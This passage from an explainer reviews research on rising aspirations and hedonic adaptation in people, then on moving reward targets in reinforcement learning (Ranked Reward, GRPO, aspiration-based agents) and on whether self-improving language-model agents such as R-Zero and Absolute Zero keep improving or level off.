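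Some of the adaptation that surveys find may come from how people answer. Someone whose life has improved may judge it by a stricter standard and give it the same 7 out of 10 as before. Daniel Kahneman and Alan Krueger called this the "aspirations treadmill". *Asymmetric affective forecasting errors and their correlation with subjective well-being* quotes their account, in which people can feel better yet report no more satisfaction than before. A rising target would then make it look as if the feeling had faded. Kahneman (2008) later named the idea in *The sad tale of the aspiration treadmill*, his reply when the website Edge asked scientists what they had changed their minds about.

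*Scale Norming Undermines the Use of Life Satisfaction Scale Data* warns that studies may overestimate adaptation for a similar reason, and checks this against plots of people's satisfaction over ten years. Of 1,127 people whose plots moved by more than one point in total, only 147 ended close enough to their starting point to count as even possible cases of adaptation. Memory may distort such plots, but they suggest that a full return to baseline is less common than the treadmill implies.

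### Do wants rise with income?

Wants rise with income, but by a smaller percentage. *The Role of Income Aspirations in Individual Happiness* (Stutzer, 2003) used interviews in which more than 4,000 Swiss residents stated what monthly income they would consider "sufficient" for their household. Household income averaged 5,653 francs a month, and the amount considered sufficient averaged 4,422. Households with a 10% higher income named a figure 4.2% higher. In a separate panel, a 10% higher income in one year went with a 4.5% higher minimum requirement in the next.

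Satisfaction depended mainly on the gap between income and aspiration. Doubling a household's income was associated with a rise in satisfaction of 0.185 points on a ten-point scale. Among people with the same aspiration, the rise was about 0.30 points, so higher aspirations cancelled nearly 40% of the benefit. Earlier Dutch research had put this loss at about 60%.

Whether such a target settles depends on how closely it follows income. Suppose a household wants 20% more than it has and works until it gets it. If its target rises by about 4.2% for every 10% of extra income, its income catches up with the target at 37% above the starting level. Other households' income matters too, because Stutzer found that aspirations were 1.9% higher where average community income was 10% higher. If everyone's income grows together, the two percentages roughly add up, and the household settles at about 60%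 above its starting level. The household would never catch up only if its target rose by the full 10%.

The effect of the community was 2.3% for people who had contact with their neighbours and 1.2% for people who didn't. A higher cost of living in rich communities would affect both groups, so at least part of the effect probably comes from comparison with others.

Aspirations also seem to ratchet, rising more readily than they fall. People whose finances had improved adjusted their aspirations faster and further than people whose finances had worsened. As in the earlier calculations, though, ratcheting leads to unbounded growth only if something keeps raising the target.

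These figures come mostly from comparing different people at one time, so they don't prove that a raise changes anyone's wants. People who understate their income may also understate what they need, and unhappy people may believe they need more. When Stutzer left out the 137 least satisfied people, the link between aspirations and satisfaction weakened somewhat but did not disappear. "Sufficient" is also a modest standard, and an ambitious person's target may follow income more closely.

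Easterlin's *Income and Happiness* describes the same process over a lifetime. Young people have fairly similar material aspirations whatever their income, so those with more money are happier. As incomes grow, aspirations grow too and undercut the gain in happiness. People don't foresee this, so they expect to be happier in future, like those with projection bias in the earlier examples.

The economist Richard Easterlin is better known for a paradox he described in 1974. At any one time, richer people are happier on average than poorer people in the same country, but happiness does not rise over the long run as a country gets richer. In the United States, it stayed flat or fell slightly over about seven decades in which real incomes more than tripled. Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers disputed the paradox in 2008. They found that Japan's survey questions had changed, and that satisfaction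 rose with national income during periods when the wording stayed the same. Easterlin answered that such periods are too short to separate a trend from the ups and downs of the economy, and he was still defending the paradox in 2022. The two sides still disagree about which data can show a trend. Even if Easterlin is right, the paradox is weak evidence that people want more as they get richer, because it has several possible explanations. *Social comparison and segregation reveal well-being traps* lists adaptation as one of them. But people may also care about their rank, which can't rise for everyone, and in the United States much of the growth went to the richest households.

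Few people say they want unlimited wealth. Bain and Bongiorno (2022), in *Evidence from 33 countries challenges the assumption of unlimited wants*, had 7,860 people imagine their absolutely ideal life and choose how much money it would take, from $10,000 to $100 billion. CUSP's *Is modern economics built on a lie?* reports that fewer than a quarter chose the maximum and most thought $10 million or less would be enough. Economists objected that wants are insatiable and that the study had overlooked evidence for this from Easterlin and colleagues, who used American surveys from 1975 to 1991. The objection has some force, because a person who would be content with $10 million today may want more after getting it, and a single survey can't detect that. But most of these people named sums far beyond anything they are likely to earn, so their wants could rise a good deal before reaching those sums.

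### Why would feelings adapt at all?

Adaptation may help people choose well. In *Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness*, Rayo and Becker (2005) treat happiness as a measuring device with limited range and precision. They imagine an early human gathering fruit. She can see where the fruit and the dangers are, and she picks the plan she expects to make her happiest on average. Natural selection can't fix the right route for every landscape in advance. It can only favour people whose happiness depends on their harvest in a way that leads them to good choices.

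Two limits make this difficult. Her body can produce feelings only within a certain range, say 0 to 1. She also can't tell two plans apart if their expected happiness differs by less than some minimum, say 0.05. Suppose her best plan yields 10 kilos on average and another yields 9, while luck moves each harvest up or down with a standard deviation of 2 kilos.

| How happiness depends on the harvest | Expected happiness, 10-kilo plan | Expected happiness, 9-kilo plan | Difference |
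|---|---|---|---|
| Rises evenly from 0 at no fruit to 1 at 100 kilos | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Jumps from 0 to 1 at 9.5 kilos | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Jumps from 0 to 1 at 20 kilos | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Most of the even scale's range covers harvests that never occur, so she can't feel the difference between the plans. A jump between the two averages makes the felt difference twenty times larger. A jump at 20 kilos doesn't help, because neither plan ever yields that much. Rayo and Becker prove that, under their assumptions about luck, a single jump is the best design. As perception becomes finer, the jump moves toward the average yield of the best plan, here 10 kilos. If feelings have no fixed limit but strain the body more as they get stronger, the jump can become an S-shaped curve like the one in prospect theory.

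The jump works only while it stays close to what she can achieve. If fruit becomes plentiful and her best plan yields 30 kilos, a jump at 10 would make her happy whatever she did. The reference point should therefore equal the best forecast of her harvest, assuming she chooses well. If luck carries over completely from one day to the next, that forecast is yesterday's harvest, and she is happy only when she beats it. If luck carries over only partly, the forecast is a weighted average of past harvests and a fixed level.

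Neighbours' harvests also improve the forecast, because neighbours share weather. When a neighbour's harvest rises permanently and hers does not, her reference point rises and she is likely to be less happy. In the simplest version of the model, her reference point returns to its old level one period later, because the neighbour's success is no longer new information.

Happiness in this model keeps returning to the same average. A gatherer's reference point already includes everything she could have predicted, so only luck can make her happy or unhappy. If luck is equally likely to help or hurt, a gatherer who always chooses the best plan is happy half the time, whether she brings home 10 kilos or 30. The economist Arthur Robson and others compare such a design to a voltmeter, which is more precise when its range suits the voltage being measured.

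The model explains how adaptation could be useful but doesn't show that it evolved for this reason. It also predicts a complete return to the average, but people who become disabled or unemployed often don't return completely. Perhaps the measuring device adjusts well only to the kinds of change that were common among our ancestors.

### Mood and surprise

Experiments on mood give the model partial support. Rutledge, Skandali and colleagues, in *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being*, had 26 people choose between safe payments and gambles for 150 rounds and rate their happiness every two or three rounds. This equation fitted their ratings well:

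happiness = baseline + *w*₁ × recent safe payments + *w*₂ × recent expected winnings + *w*₃ × recent surprises

The expected winnings are the average payout of a gamble the person chose. A surprise, which researchers call a *reward prediction error*, is the gamble's result minus that average. All three weights were positive, and surprises had a larger weight than expectations, so the same win felt better when the person had expected less. Each event's influence fell by about 39% every round, so money received five rounds ago had 8% of its original effect.

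The players' money grew from £20 to an average of £28.51, while their happiness went from 60 to 54 out of 100, a change that could easily be due to chance. In a shorter smartphone version with 18,420 participants, earnings again rose on average and happiness did not. Rutledge and colleagues connect their results with the hedonic treadmill.

The players' happiness could have stayed flat as their earnings grew even if they never adapted to anything. Their earnings were a running total, while the rounds offered much the same prospects throughout, so a person who enjoyed each payment for a few rounds would show the same pattern. Because *w*₁ is positive, the equation even implies that permanently larger safe payments would keep people happier for as long as the payments lasted. Rutledge and colleagues suggest that people would adapt to such a change by updating what they expect, but these experiments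 didn't include a permanent change in payments.

*Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward* (Blain and Rutledge, 2020) separated surprise from the size of the reward. Its 75 participants repeatedly bet on one of two racing cars. Each car displayed a prize that varied randomly and independently of the car's chance of winning, so participants had to learn the chances from experience. They considered both the prize and the chances when betting, but their happiness depended on whether they won and how likely they had thought a win was. The size of the prize made little difference. Recent wins and losses alone explained happiness almost as well, so the evidence on prize size is stronger than the evidence on surprise. Mood during a game is also very different from satisfaction with life. Still, participants pursued larger prizes that made little difference to their happiness,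 so how people feel is a poor guide to the target they are pursuing.

### From a faded feeling to a higher target

Getting used to success leads people to want ever more only if they try to recover the lost pleasure by aiming higher. Someone whose pleasure in a promotion has faded could seek another one, but they could also accept the loss, spend more time with friends or take up the piano.

In Rayo and Becker's model, adaptation doesn't cause escalation. The gatherer chooses the best available plan both before and after her reference point moves, and the reference point follows her potential. If her best plan always yields 10 kilos on average, a lucky harvest of 14 may raise her reference point for a while, but she still has no better plan to switch to. She might behave differently if she could increase her potential, for instance by making better tools, but the model leaves that possibility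 out.

People who don't foresee adaptation have a stronger reason to keep going, because they expect each new goal to bring lasting happiness. *The evolution of decision and experienced utilities* (Robson and Samuelson, 2011) offers an evolutionary explanation for this error. For example, people who think about moving to California expect to be much happier there, yet Californians are no happier than anyone else. Robson and Samuelson separate *decision utility*, the value that guides a choice, from *experienced utility*, the reward felt afterwards. As in Rayo and Becker's model, both utilities have a limited range, and people make mistakes when choosing between options whose values are close.

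Suppose someone makes two choices in a row. The reference point must move according to how the first choice turned out if it is to guide the second precisely. But a person who foresaw this would have a reason to hold back on the first choice, as in the ratchet effect. People who don't foresee the change would therefore choose better and leave more descendants. This argument explains why a person might be disappointed again and again without learning to expect it, but it doesn't establish that the disappointment makes them aim higher next time.

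If getting used to wealth makes people want more of it, lottery winners should seek more money after they win. In a 2017 study of Swedish winners, Cesarini, Lindqvist, Östling and Matthew Notowidigdo found that people worked somewhat less after winning. Their annual earnings fell by roughly 1% of the prize, and the reduction lasted. We would expect this of people who are closer to having enough. However, winners seem to remain more satisfied for years, so their satisfaction may not have faded enough to make them seek more. The prize could also have paid for any new wants without extra work.

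People may also pursue more for reasons unrelated to how they feel. *A Reassessment of the Relationship between GDP and Life Satisfaction* cites evidence that people may choose a higher income even when they can predict that high aspirations will make them less satisfied. They might want money for their children or for the respect it brings. Such a person could keep raising a target without trying to recover any pleasure.

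Drug use seems to be the clearest case of people and animals seeking more of something to regain a feeling they have lost. In an experiment by Serge Ahmed and George Koob (1998), rats with six hours of access to cocaine a day took more and more of it, while rats with one hour a day took a fairly steady amount. Ahmed and Koob proposed that heavy use had shifted the rats' hedonic baseline, so that they needed more of the drug to get the same effect.

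The neuroscientists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson explain addiction differently. They distinguish *wanting*, the pull toward a reward, from *liking*, the pleasure of getting it, and trace the two to partly separate systems in the brain. Rats that had lost nearly all the dopamine in the relevant parts of the brain stopped seeking food and would have starved without help. But the rats' faces still showed the usual signs of pleasure when researchers put sugar solution in their mouths. In Berridge and Robinson's theory, repeated drug use makes the wanting system more sensitive, so an addict can crave a drug more while enjoying it the same amount or less.

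If they are right, wants can escalate without any attempt to restore a lost feeling, and preventing people from getting used to success would not stop the escalation. It would also be a mistake to infer from how long pleasure lasts whether a target is rising, so the target has to be measured directly, as Stutzer did with income. The same applies to artificial agents, whose targets can rise whether or not they have feelings. In the simulations in *The pursuit of happiness*, constantly rising aspirations helped an agent perform better in a changing environment while its computed satisfaction kept falling.

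## What happens when a learning program is rewarded for beating its own record?

A program rewarded for beating its own record often learns faster than one rewarded for its raw score, and its target usually levels off when the program stops improving. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives numerical rewards and adjusts itself to increase their total. The designer decides how to compute the reward and can base it on a target that changes with the program's own results.

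### Ranked Reward

Programs such as AlphaZero learned Go and chess by playing against themselves, which gave them an opponent of equal strength. A program that wins or loses every game learns little, because nothing it tries changes the outcome. Many practical problems have no opponent, so *Ranked Reward* (Laterre, Cohen and colleagues, 2018) used the program's recent scores instead.

Their program packs rectangles or boxes into the smallest possible container. In two dimensions, the score is the perimeter of a square with the same area as all the items together, divided by the perimeter of the actual packing. A perfect packing scores 1. Training repeats these steps:

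1. The program packs 50 sets of items, using a neural network to guide its search through the possible placements.
2. It adds each score to a list of its last 250 scores.
3. It takes a chosen percentile of the list as the threshold. At the 75th percentile, a quarter of recent scores are at least that high.
4. A packing above the threshold earns 1, and one below it earns −1. One exactly level earns 1 or −1 at random, except that a perfect packing always earns 1.
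5. The network learns to favour the placements that led to success.

Laterre and colleagues compared three thresholds with training on the raw score, using sets of ten items. The middle column shows values calculated for a program whose ability stays constant, ignoring ties.

| Reward based on | Successes expected in 50 packings | Result in training |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score | – | Lowest average score and fewest perfect packings |
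| 50th percentile | 25 | Better than the raw score, but slow to favour perfect packings |
| 75th percentile | 12 or 13 | Best of the four, with almost no imperfect packings left |
| 90th percentile | 5 | Fast, but slower than the 75th, with more poor packings left |

The raw score works badly because a perfect packing earns 1 and the next best earns 0.96, a difference that is hard to learn from. A threshold between the two scores turns that difference into success or failure, much like the jump in happiness in Rayo and Becker's model. With the threshold at the 50th percentile, though, many mediocre packings also count as successes. At the 90th, so few packings succeed early on that the program has little to learn from. Even a packing clearly better than its average rarely succeeds, and Laterre and colleagues suggest that the program then resembles a player facing an opponent who is too strong.

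The threshold can't rise above 1, the highest score a packing can get. If it is set at the 75th percentile of recent scores, it reaches 1 once a quarter of the recent packings are perfect, and then only perfect packings succeed. The program can meet this target every time. The threshold can also fall, because each score drops off the list after five rounds, so this isn't ratcheting.

The random rule for ties stops a program from succeeding every time by repeating its usual score. Without the exception for perfect packings, a coin toss would decide the reward even for a program that packed everything perfectly. But a designer can write such an exception only if the task's best possible score is known.

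The advantage of ranking also depended on the task. When Laterre and colleagues tested the trained networks without any search, ranking helped a good deal with boxes. On problems with 50 boxes, the average score was 0.762 after training on raw scores, 0.838 with the 50th percentile and 0.816 with the 75th. Ranking did not help with 50 flat rectangles, where the average was 0.960 with either raw scores or the 50th percentile and 0.952 with the 75th.

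In the earlier calculations, an agent rewarded for beating its record did best by improving as slowly as possible. Ranked Reward doesn't create this incentive, because it credits each placement only with the result of that packing, not with an easier threshold later on. The network also doesn't receive the list of scores as an input, so it can't adjust its placements to them.

### When the list fills up with equal scores

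A target based on recent scores can stop rising long before the program reaches the best possible result. In *Tackling Morpion Solitaire with AlphaZero-like Ranked Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Preuss and colleagues (2020) applied the method to a pencil-and-paper game in which a player adds circles to a grid and draws lines through five at a time, trying to make as many moves as possible. Their program reached 67 moves, one short of the best human score. Another search program had reached 82, and mathematicians had proved that nobody can exceed 121. Wang and colleagues warn that if the list of recent scores is too short, it fills with scores close to 67 and training gets stuck. They didn't test the same program without the moving target, so its score doesn't show how much the target contributed.

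*Reinforcement learning enhanced quantum-inspired algorithm for combinatorial optimization* (Beloborodov, Ulanov and colleagues, 2020) changes the rewards to solve this problem. Its program adjusts a setting in an algorithm that divides the points of a network into two groups, aiming to make the total weight of the links between them as large as possible. On one network, solutions with a total weight of 11,617 are easy to find, and the best known solution has 11,620. Once most of the recent scores are 11,617, the threshold is 11,617 too. Because ties are rewarded at random, half of these solutions earn 1, the same as a rare better one, so the rewards barely distinguish them.

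Their Rescaled Ranked Reward uses the 99th percentile. A score above it earns 0.99, and a score below it loses 0.01. A tie earns whatever makes the average reward over the recent list zero:

reward for a tie = (0.01 × share below − 0.99 × share above) ÷ share tied

Suppose half a percent of recent scores are above the threshold. If another 20% equal it, a tie earns a reward of 0.015. If the program instead repeats that score 90% of the time, a tie loses 0.004, while a better solution still earns 0.99. This small penalty discourages the program from repeating an old success, so the target can start rising again.

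Beloborodov and colleagues tested both rules on ten networks, with three training runs for each. Programs trained from scratch matched the best known solution in 73% of cases with the rescaled rewards and 53% with the original ones. After initial training on random networks, the figures were 80% and 70%. On two of the ten networks, the rescaled version still got stuck on a slightly worse solution.

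### Agents with expectations and aspirations

Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan, in *The pursuit of happiness*, gave simulated agents a reward with three parts:

reward = *w*₁ × *r* + *w*₂ × (*r* − expected value) + *w*₃ × (*r* − aspiration)

Here *r* is the task's own reward, such as 1 for each step spent on a square with food. The expected value is the agent's current estimate of how good its action is, which changes as the agent learns. The aspiration is a number set by the designers, which stays fixed unless they change it. Not all of these agents are therefore trying to beat their own records, but the formula can be used to compare a reference point that changes with experience to one that doesn't.

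For each kind of agent, Dubey and colleagues searched for the weights, aspiration and learning settings with which it collected the most food. The table gives the average food reward over a lifetime in 100 small grid worlds. A lifetime lasted 2,500 steps when the food stayed put and 5,000 steps when it moved every 1,250 steps.

| Parts of the reward in use | Food stays put | Food moves |
|---|---|---|
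| Task reward only | 1,322 | 840 |
| Expectation only | 1,447 | 1,483 |
| Comparison with aspiration only | 2,097 | 2,669 |
| Expectation and comparison | 2,067 | 2,846 |

When the food stayed in one place, the aspiration accounted for nearly all the difference in performance. An agent with an aspiration of 0.9 gets −0.9 on every empty square, so it values the squares it has visited less than unvisited ones, which still have their starting value of zero. It therefore keeps moving to new squares until it finds the food. An agent that gets only the task reward values visited and unvisited empty squares equally, so it wanders at random.

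When the food moves, an agent must also give up on a square that used to have food. The agent with only the task reward learns to value the food square at up to 100, because it expects to stay there and gives each later reward 99% of the weight of the one before. This estimate takes a long time to fall once the food has gone. With an aspiration of 0.95, each step on the food is worth 0.05, and the estimate levels off at 5. Adding the expectation term lowers it to about 1.04, so the agent leaves an empty food square much sooner.

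### An aspiration that is too high

A fixed aspiration can also make an agent avoid the reward it is seeking. In a larger world with little food, Dubey and colleagues sent the agent back to the start each time it ate. The start had no food, so each return brought a small penalty relative to the aspiration, and the agent's estimate of the start's value kept falling. Because eating led back to the start, the food became less attractive too. One agent learned to take three steps to reach food that was one step away.

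One test used a corridor of four squares and an aspiration deliberately set at 0.6, three times the best level. The agent knew the right route after 20 steps, was turning away from the food by step 60 and had recovered by step 100. The expectation term counteracted the turn away from the food. As the agent came to expect little from the starting square, an ordinary return was better than expected, which offset part of the penalty.

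Lowering the aspiration also helped. In the larger world, an agent using only comparison averaged 132 with a fixed aspiration. According to the paper, it did considerably better when the designers cut the aspiration by 10% halfway through its life, and it then outperformed the agent with both expectation and comparison. But the paper lists the same mean (145.15) and standard deviation (11.13) for these two agents. One pair of figures is probably a copying error, so we can't tell from them which agent did better. The agent with all three parts averaged 153.

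### Why the benefit lies in exploration

Subtracting a fixed aspiration from every reward can't change which course of action is best in a task that never ends. With later rewards discounted by *g* a step, as before, the subtraction lowers the total for every plan by the same amount:

aspiration ÷ (1 − *g*)

With an aspiration of 0.9 and *g* at 0.99, every plan loses 90 points, so a fully informed agent would behave exactly as it would without the aspiration.

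A learning agent behaves differently because it hasn't tried everything yet. Starting with estimates of zero and subtracting 0.9 from each reward has the same effect as leaving the rewards alone and starting with estimates of 90. The agent's estimates for untried actions are then high, and most of the actions it tries turn out worse than estimated, so it keeps trying others. *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2022) extends this equivalence to agents that use neural networks. In the paper's maze, an agent found the goal faster with a constant subtracted from its rewards than with a standard bonus for reaching rarely visited places. Adding a constant has the opposite effect and makes an agent keep to actions it has already tried.

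Dubey and colleagues report that in their tests, comparison was not the same as starting with optimistic estimates. However, their learning rule makes the two equivalent for an agent that uses only comparison with a fixed aspiration, if the starting estimates are exactly right. This simple equivalence doesn't extend to their other agents, whose expectations or aspirations change.

Subtracting the target from the reward does matter if the agent can end the task. Suppose the agent averages a reward of 0.5 a step and its target is 0.9. Continuing for 100 steps would give it a total of −40 after the subtraction, while stopping at once would give it 0. A target that encourages exploration in an endless task can therefore make an agent quit a task it is able to end.

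The subtracted target can also be a running average of the agent's own rewards, which rises as the agent improves. This method is called *reward centering*. If the average reward is 5 and *g* is 0.99, every estimate contains the same 500 points, which can obscure the small differences between actions. Removing them lets the agent learn those differences sooner. *Reward Centering* (2024) found that this can significantly improve performance in continuing tasks. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025) measured average gains of 9% to 158% on simulated robots, depending on the learning algorithm. The agent still pursues the same task reward, and the running average only helps with the calculation.

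### A target that never stopped rising

One agent in *The pursuit of happiness* chose repeatedly among ten options whose average payoffs drifted at random. Its designers raised its aspiration by 0.005 at every step. Over 5,000 steps, its total payoff averaged 34,609, compared with 32,220 for an agent with no aspiration and 30,880 for one with the best fixed aspiration.

The rising aspiration probably helped by making neglected options look better. An agent updates its estimate of an option only when it chooses that option. If it hasn't tried one for 200 steps, its estimate still reflects an aspiration one point lower than the current one, so the option looks a point better than it should. The agent eventually tries it again, which is useful when payoffs drift.

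The agent's aspiration rose from 1.5 to 26.5, although by the end even the best of the ten options would typically have given a reward of only about 11. The agent still made one choice per step, so its effort and resources did not grow. Only its target escalated without bound, as a result of a schedule the designers had chosen because it worked.

Agents didn't always need rising aspirations. When payoffs didn't drift and one option was clearly best, an agent whose aspiration rose to 3.5 and then stayed there collected 4,796. A standard method that favours rarely tried options collected 4,876 without any aspiration. When all ten options paid nearly the same, aspirations didn't help, and the agents' computed satisfaction was lower throughout.

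### Scoring a language model against its own answers

The programs above were small and worked on puzzles or toy worlds, but developers now train language models with a related comparison. In group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024, a model answers the same question several times. The training software gives each answer a reward, often 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't, and then computes:

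score = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

Training makes answers with positive scores more likely and answers with negative scores less likely. *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (2026) explains that the group average replaces a second network that older methods trained to predict the reward. With eight answers to a question, the formula gives:

| Correct answers | Group average | Score of a correct answer | Score of a wrong answer |
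|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.125 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | – |

The average rises as the model gets better at the question, so a correct answer that scored 2.65 early in training may score 0.38 later. But each answer is scored against the model's other current answers, not its past ones. If an improvement raised the reward of all eight answers from 0.4 to 0.6, they would still all score zero. Ranked Reward would count them as successes, because it compares new results with earlier ones.

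Comparing answers to the same question also removes a weakness of Ranked Reward. In bin packing, a good packing of an awkward set of boxes could fall short of a threshold based on easier sets. Laterre and colleagues tried having their program solve the same problem several times, but saw no improvement because their problems were all about equally hard. Questions for language models differ much more in difficulty, so with a common threshold, the reward would often depend on how hard the question was instead of how good the answer was.

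Subtracting the average leaves the model's objective unchanged. Adding the same amount to every answer's score would push every answer's probability up, but probabilities must add up to one, so these changes would cancel out on average. Dividing by the standard deviation has more effect, because it changes how much each question counts. It multiplies the differences between answers' scores by about 3 when one or seven of eight answers are correct, and by 2 when four are.

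When rewards are either 0 or 1, the target cannot rise above 1, and the model stops learning from a question when it always gets it right or always gets it wrong. *Smaller Models are Natural Explorers for Policy-Level Diversity in GRPO* (2026) treats this loss of signal as a reason to look for more varied answers. Once the model always answers correctly, further progress needs harder questions, which people can supply or a system can write for itself.

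All correct answers to a question get the same score. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that GRPO therefore does not favor any particular way of dividing a model's probability among them. The reward works like Simon's satisfactory outcome, since a correct answer gets no extra reward for being more elegant. *FIPO* (2026) points out that every word or word fragment within an answer also gets the same score, whatever it contributed. Researchers have built on the formula while keeping the comparison, and *MDP-GRPO* (2026) uses the formula as the baseline for training models to follow several instructions at once.

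This target is part of the training software, not the model. The software computes the average after the model has answered, and the model never needs to receive it. The comparison stops when training ends. It has helped shape the finished model's answers, but it doesn't leave the model with a standard that rises after each success. A model might still acquire ambitions of its own during training, but the use of GRPO is not evidence that it has.

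### Rewards for learning progress

An agent can hold a moving target itself if it uses its own expectations to choose what to do next. Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, proposes an agent that picks goals by how much better it would do at them than it currently expects:

appeal of a goal = actual value of pursuing it − agent's estimate of that value

Suppose an agent in a maze can reach one exit worth 0.9 and already expects 0.9 from it. It could reach a second exit worth 0.7 but expects only 0.2. It cannot reach a third exit and expects 0 from it. Each exit's appeal is the gap between what the agent could get and what it expects, so the three appeals are 0, 0.5 and 0, and the agent heads for the second exit. Once it expects 0.7 from that exit, the appeal falls to 0 and the agent looks for something else to learn.

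A goal's appeal is the sum of the surprises the agent will meet on the way to it, and the intermediate terms cancel as in the earlier telescoping sum. The agent doesn't know the goal's actual value in advance, so it must predict which goals will turn out better than its estimates. This works only if the estimates change slowly enough to leave a gap between the estimated and actual values. Gershman compares the fading appeal of a mastered goal to hedonic adaptation.

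Such an agent could go on setting itself new goals for as long as it finds things it can learn. The next goal needn't be harder than the last or take more resources, though, and an agent that had mastered everything within reach would find nothing appealing. Gershman also describes a version that keeps some interest in the value itself:

appeal = actual value − (1 − *α*) × estimated value

When *α* is 0.2, the first exit has an appeal of 0.18 and the second 0.54. After the agent has mastered both, the first exit's appeal is still 0.18 but the second's has fallen to 0.14, so the agent returns to the first, which is more valuable. The agent explores until it has nothing left to learn, then becomes an ordinary maximiser.

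An agent rewarded for surprise might keep itself easy to surprise, for example by learning slowly and keeping its estimates too low. Gershman replies that slow learning would reduce the value it obtains. This deters an agent only to the extent that value counts in its objective, so the deterrent weakens as *α* approaches zero. Dubey and colleagues note that agents rewarded for changes in their prediction errors may also spend too long learning to control parts of the world that don't matter, when the task already offers rewards that could guide them.

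## Do self-improving language-model agents escalate or level off?

Most self-improving language-model agents level off. Language models that train on their own work usually improve quickly for a few rounds and then stall or get worse, though some were still improving when the experiment ended. Some systems write their own tasks and match the difficulty to what they can currently solve, so their target rises with their ability. Others work toward a fixed benchmark that people chose.

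### Tasks at the edge of ability

A system that writes its own tasks usually has a *proposer*, which invents problems, and a *solver*, which tries to answer them. Training rewards the solver for correct answers and the proposer for problems that are neither trivial nor impossible. As the solver improves, the proposer gets less reward for easy problems. *Dr. Zero* (2026), which applies this training to agents that answer questions by searching, describes how this pushes the proposer toward more complex questions. The difficulty stays slightly ahead of the solver's ability, which resembles the stretch targets in the earlier calculations.

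Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, trained one model to both set and solve problems about computer programs. The model writes a program and an input, and software runs the program to find the output. The model must then predict the output, find an input that produces a given output, or reconstruct the program from examples. Training began with one program that returns its input, and people supplied no other problems.

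Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, used two copies of a model and mathematics questions, with nothing outside the system to check the answers. Each round has four steps:

1. The proposer trains for five steps and then writes 8,000 questions.
2. The solver answers each question ten times, and its most common answer counts as correct.
3. The software keeps the questions on which three to seven of the ten answers agree with the most common one.
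4. The solver trains on these questions for 15 steps.

The two systems reward the proposer differently:

Absolute Zero: reward = 1 − share of attempts that succeed (0 if all or none succeed)

R-Zero: reward = 1 − 2 × |share of answers that agree − ½|

| Share that succeed or agree | Absolute Zero | R-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | – |
| 10% | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 1 |
| 90% | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 |

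R-Zero counts the solver's most common answer as right, so the measured share of right answers can't be 0%. Its proposer is rewarded most for questions that the solver seems to get right half the time. The solver trains with group-relative rewards, so it learns nothing from a question whose answers all score the same. The variance of a right-or-wrong score is *p* × (1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of right answers. It peaks at 0.25 when *p* is 50% and falls to 0.09 at 10% or 90%.

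Absolute Zero's reward is highest for tasks that the solver rarely manages. In *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025) gave it a reward that peaks when the solver succeeds 50% of the time, and its final accuracy fell by 2%. Aiming for a 50% success rate therefore doesn't seem essential.

### How far the scores rise

Huang and colleagues ran R-Zero for four rounds on models of three sizes. Size is measured in parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The table shows average scores on seven mathematics tests.

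| Parameters | Before training | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 16.8 | 27.4 | 27.2 | 25.1 | 25.2 |
| 1.7 billion | 32.7 | 39.2 | 39.2 | 37.0 | 38.3 |
| 4 billion | 42.6 | 48.1 | 48.4 | 49.1 | 46.5 |

All three models gained most in the first round. The smallest then began to decline, while the largest improved for three rounds and lost about 2.5 points in the fourth. All three still finished well above where they started, and the mid-sized one had begun to recover, though Huang and colleagues call the decline a collapse.

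Absolute Zero ran longer. Its average score on coding and mathematics tests rose by 5.7 points for a model with 3 billion parameters, 10.2 for one with 7 billion and 13.2 for one with 14 billion. On tests close to the training tasks, the smallest model seemed to level off, while the two larger ones were still improving after 200 training steps.

R-Zero's tasks also got harder, though not steadily. A solver from the first round answered 59% of that round's questions correctly and 47% of the third round's. But the untrained model scored 48% on the first round's questions, 52.5% on the second's and 44% on the third's. The first-round solver may have done well on the first set partly because it had trained on similar questions. Chae and colleagues found a clearer rise in difficulty in Absolute Zero, where later questions also drew longer answers.

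A solver's success on its current questions is a poor measure of its ability. In *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025), the proposer supplied a new batch of harder questions every ten steps of a 100-step run, and the solver's accuracy dropped sharply each time. Someone who saw only these scores could think the solver was getting worse, when the questions were getting harder.

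### Why the gains stop

R-Zero's own answers became less reliable as its questions got harder. The system treats the solver's most common answer to a question as correct. If five of ten answers are 12, three are 15 and two are 20, training rewards 12, even if the correct answer is 15. The proposer is rewarded most for questions that split the solver this way, and the vote is least reliable on those questions. R-Zero's answers matched GPT-4o's on 79% of sampled questions in the first round, 69% in the second and 63% in the third. A second check, with Gemini as the judge, found that accuracy fell from 71% to 42% over four rounds for the largest model.

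These wrong answers probably don't explain the whole decline. In each round, the three models' answers were about equally reliable, yet the smallest model peaked when 71% were right and the largest when 49% were. Larger models may just be less affected by errors. Huang and colleagues suspect that a model trained only on its own output also loses variety or amplifies its biases.

Variety in the questions matters. R-Zero penalises the proposer for writing similar questions in one batch, and removing the penalty lowered the mathematics score from 49.1 to 45.8. *R-Diverse* (2026) argues that such a penalty isn't enough because it compares questions only within a batch, so the proposer can return to an old type of question in a later round. The penalty also compares wording, so it treats a question about two taps filling a bath as different from one about two painters sharing a wall, although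 both require the same skill.

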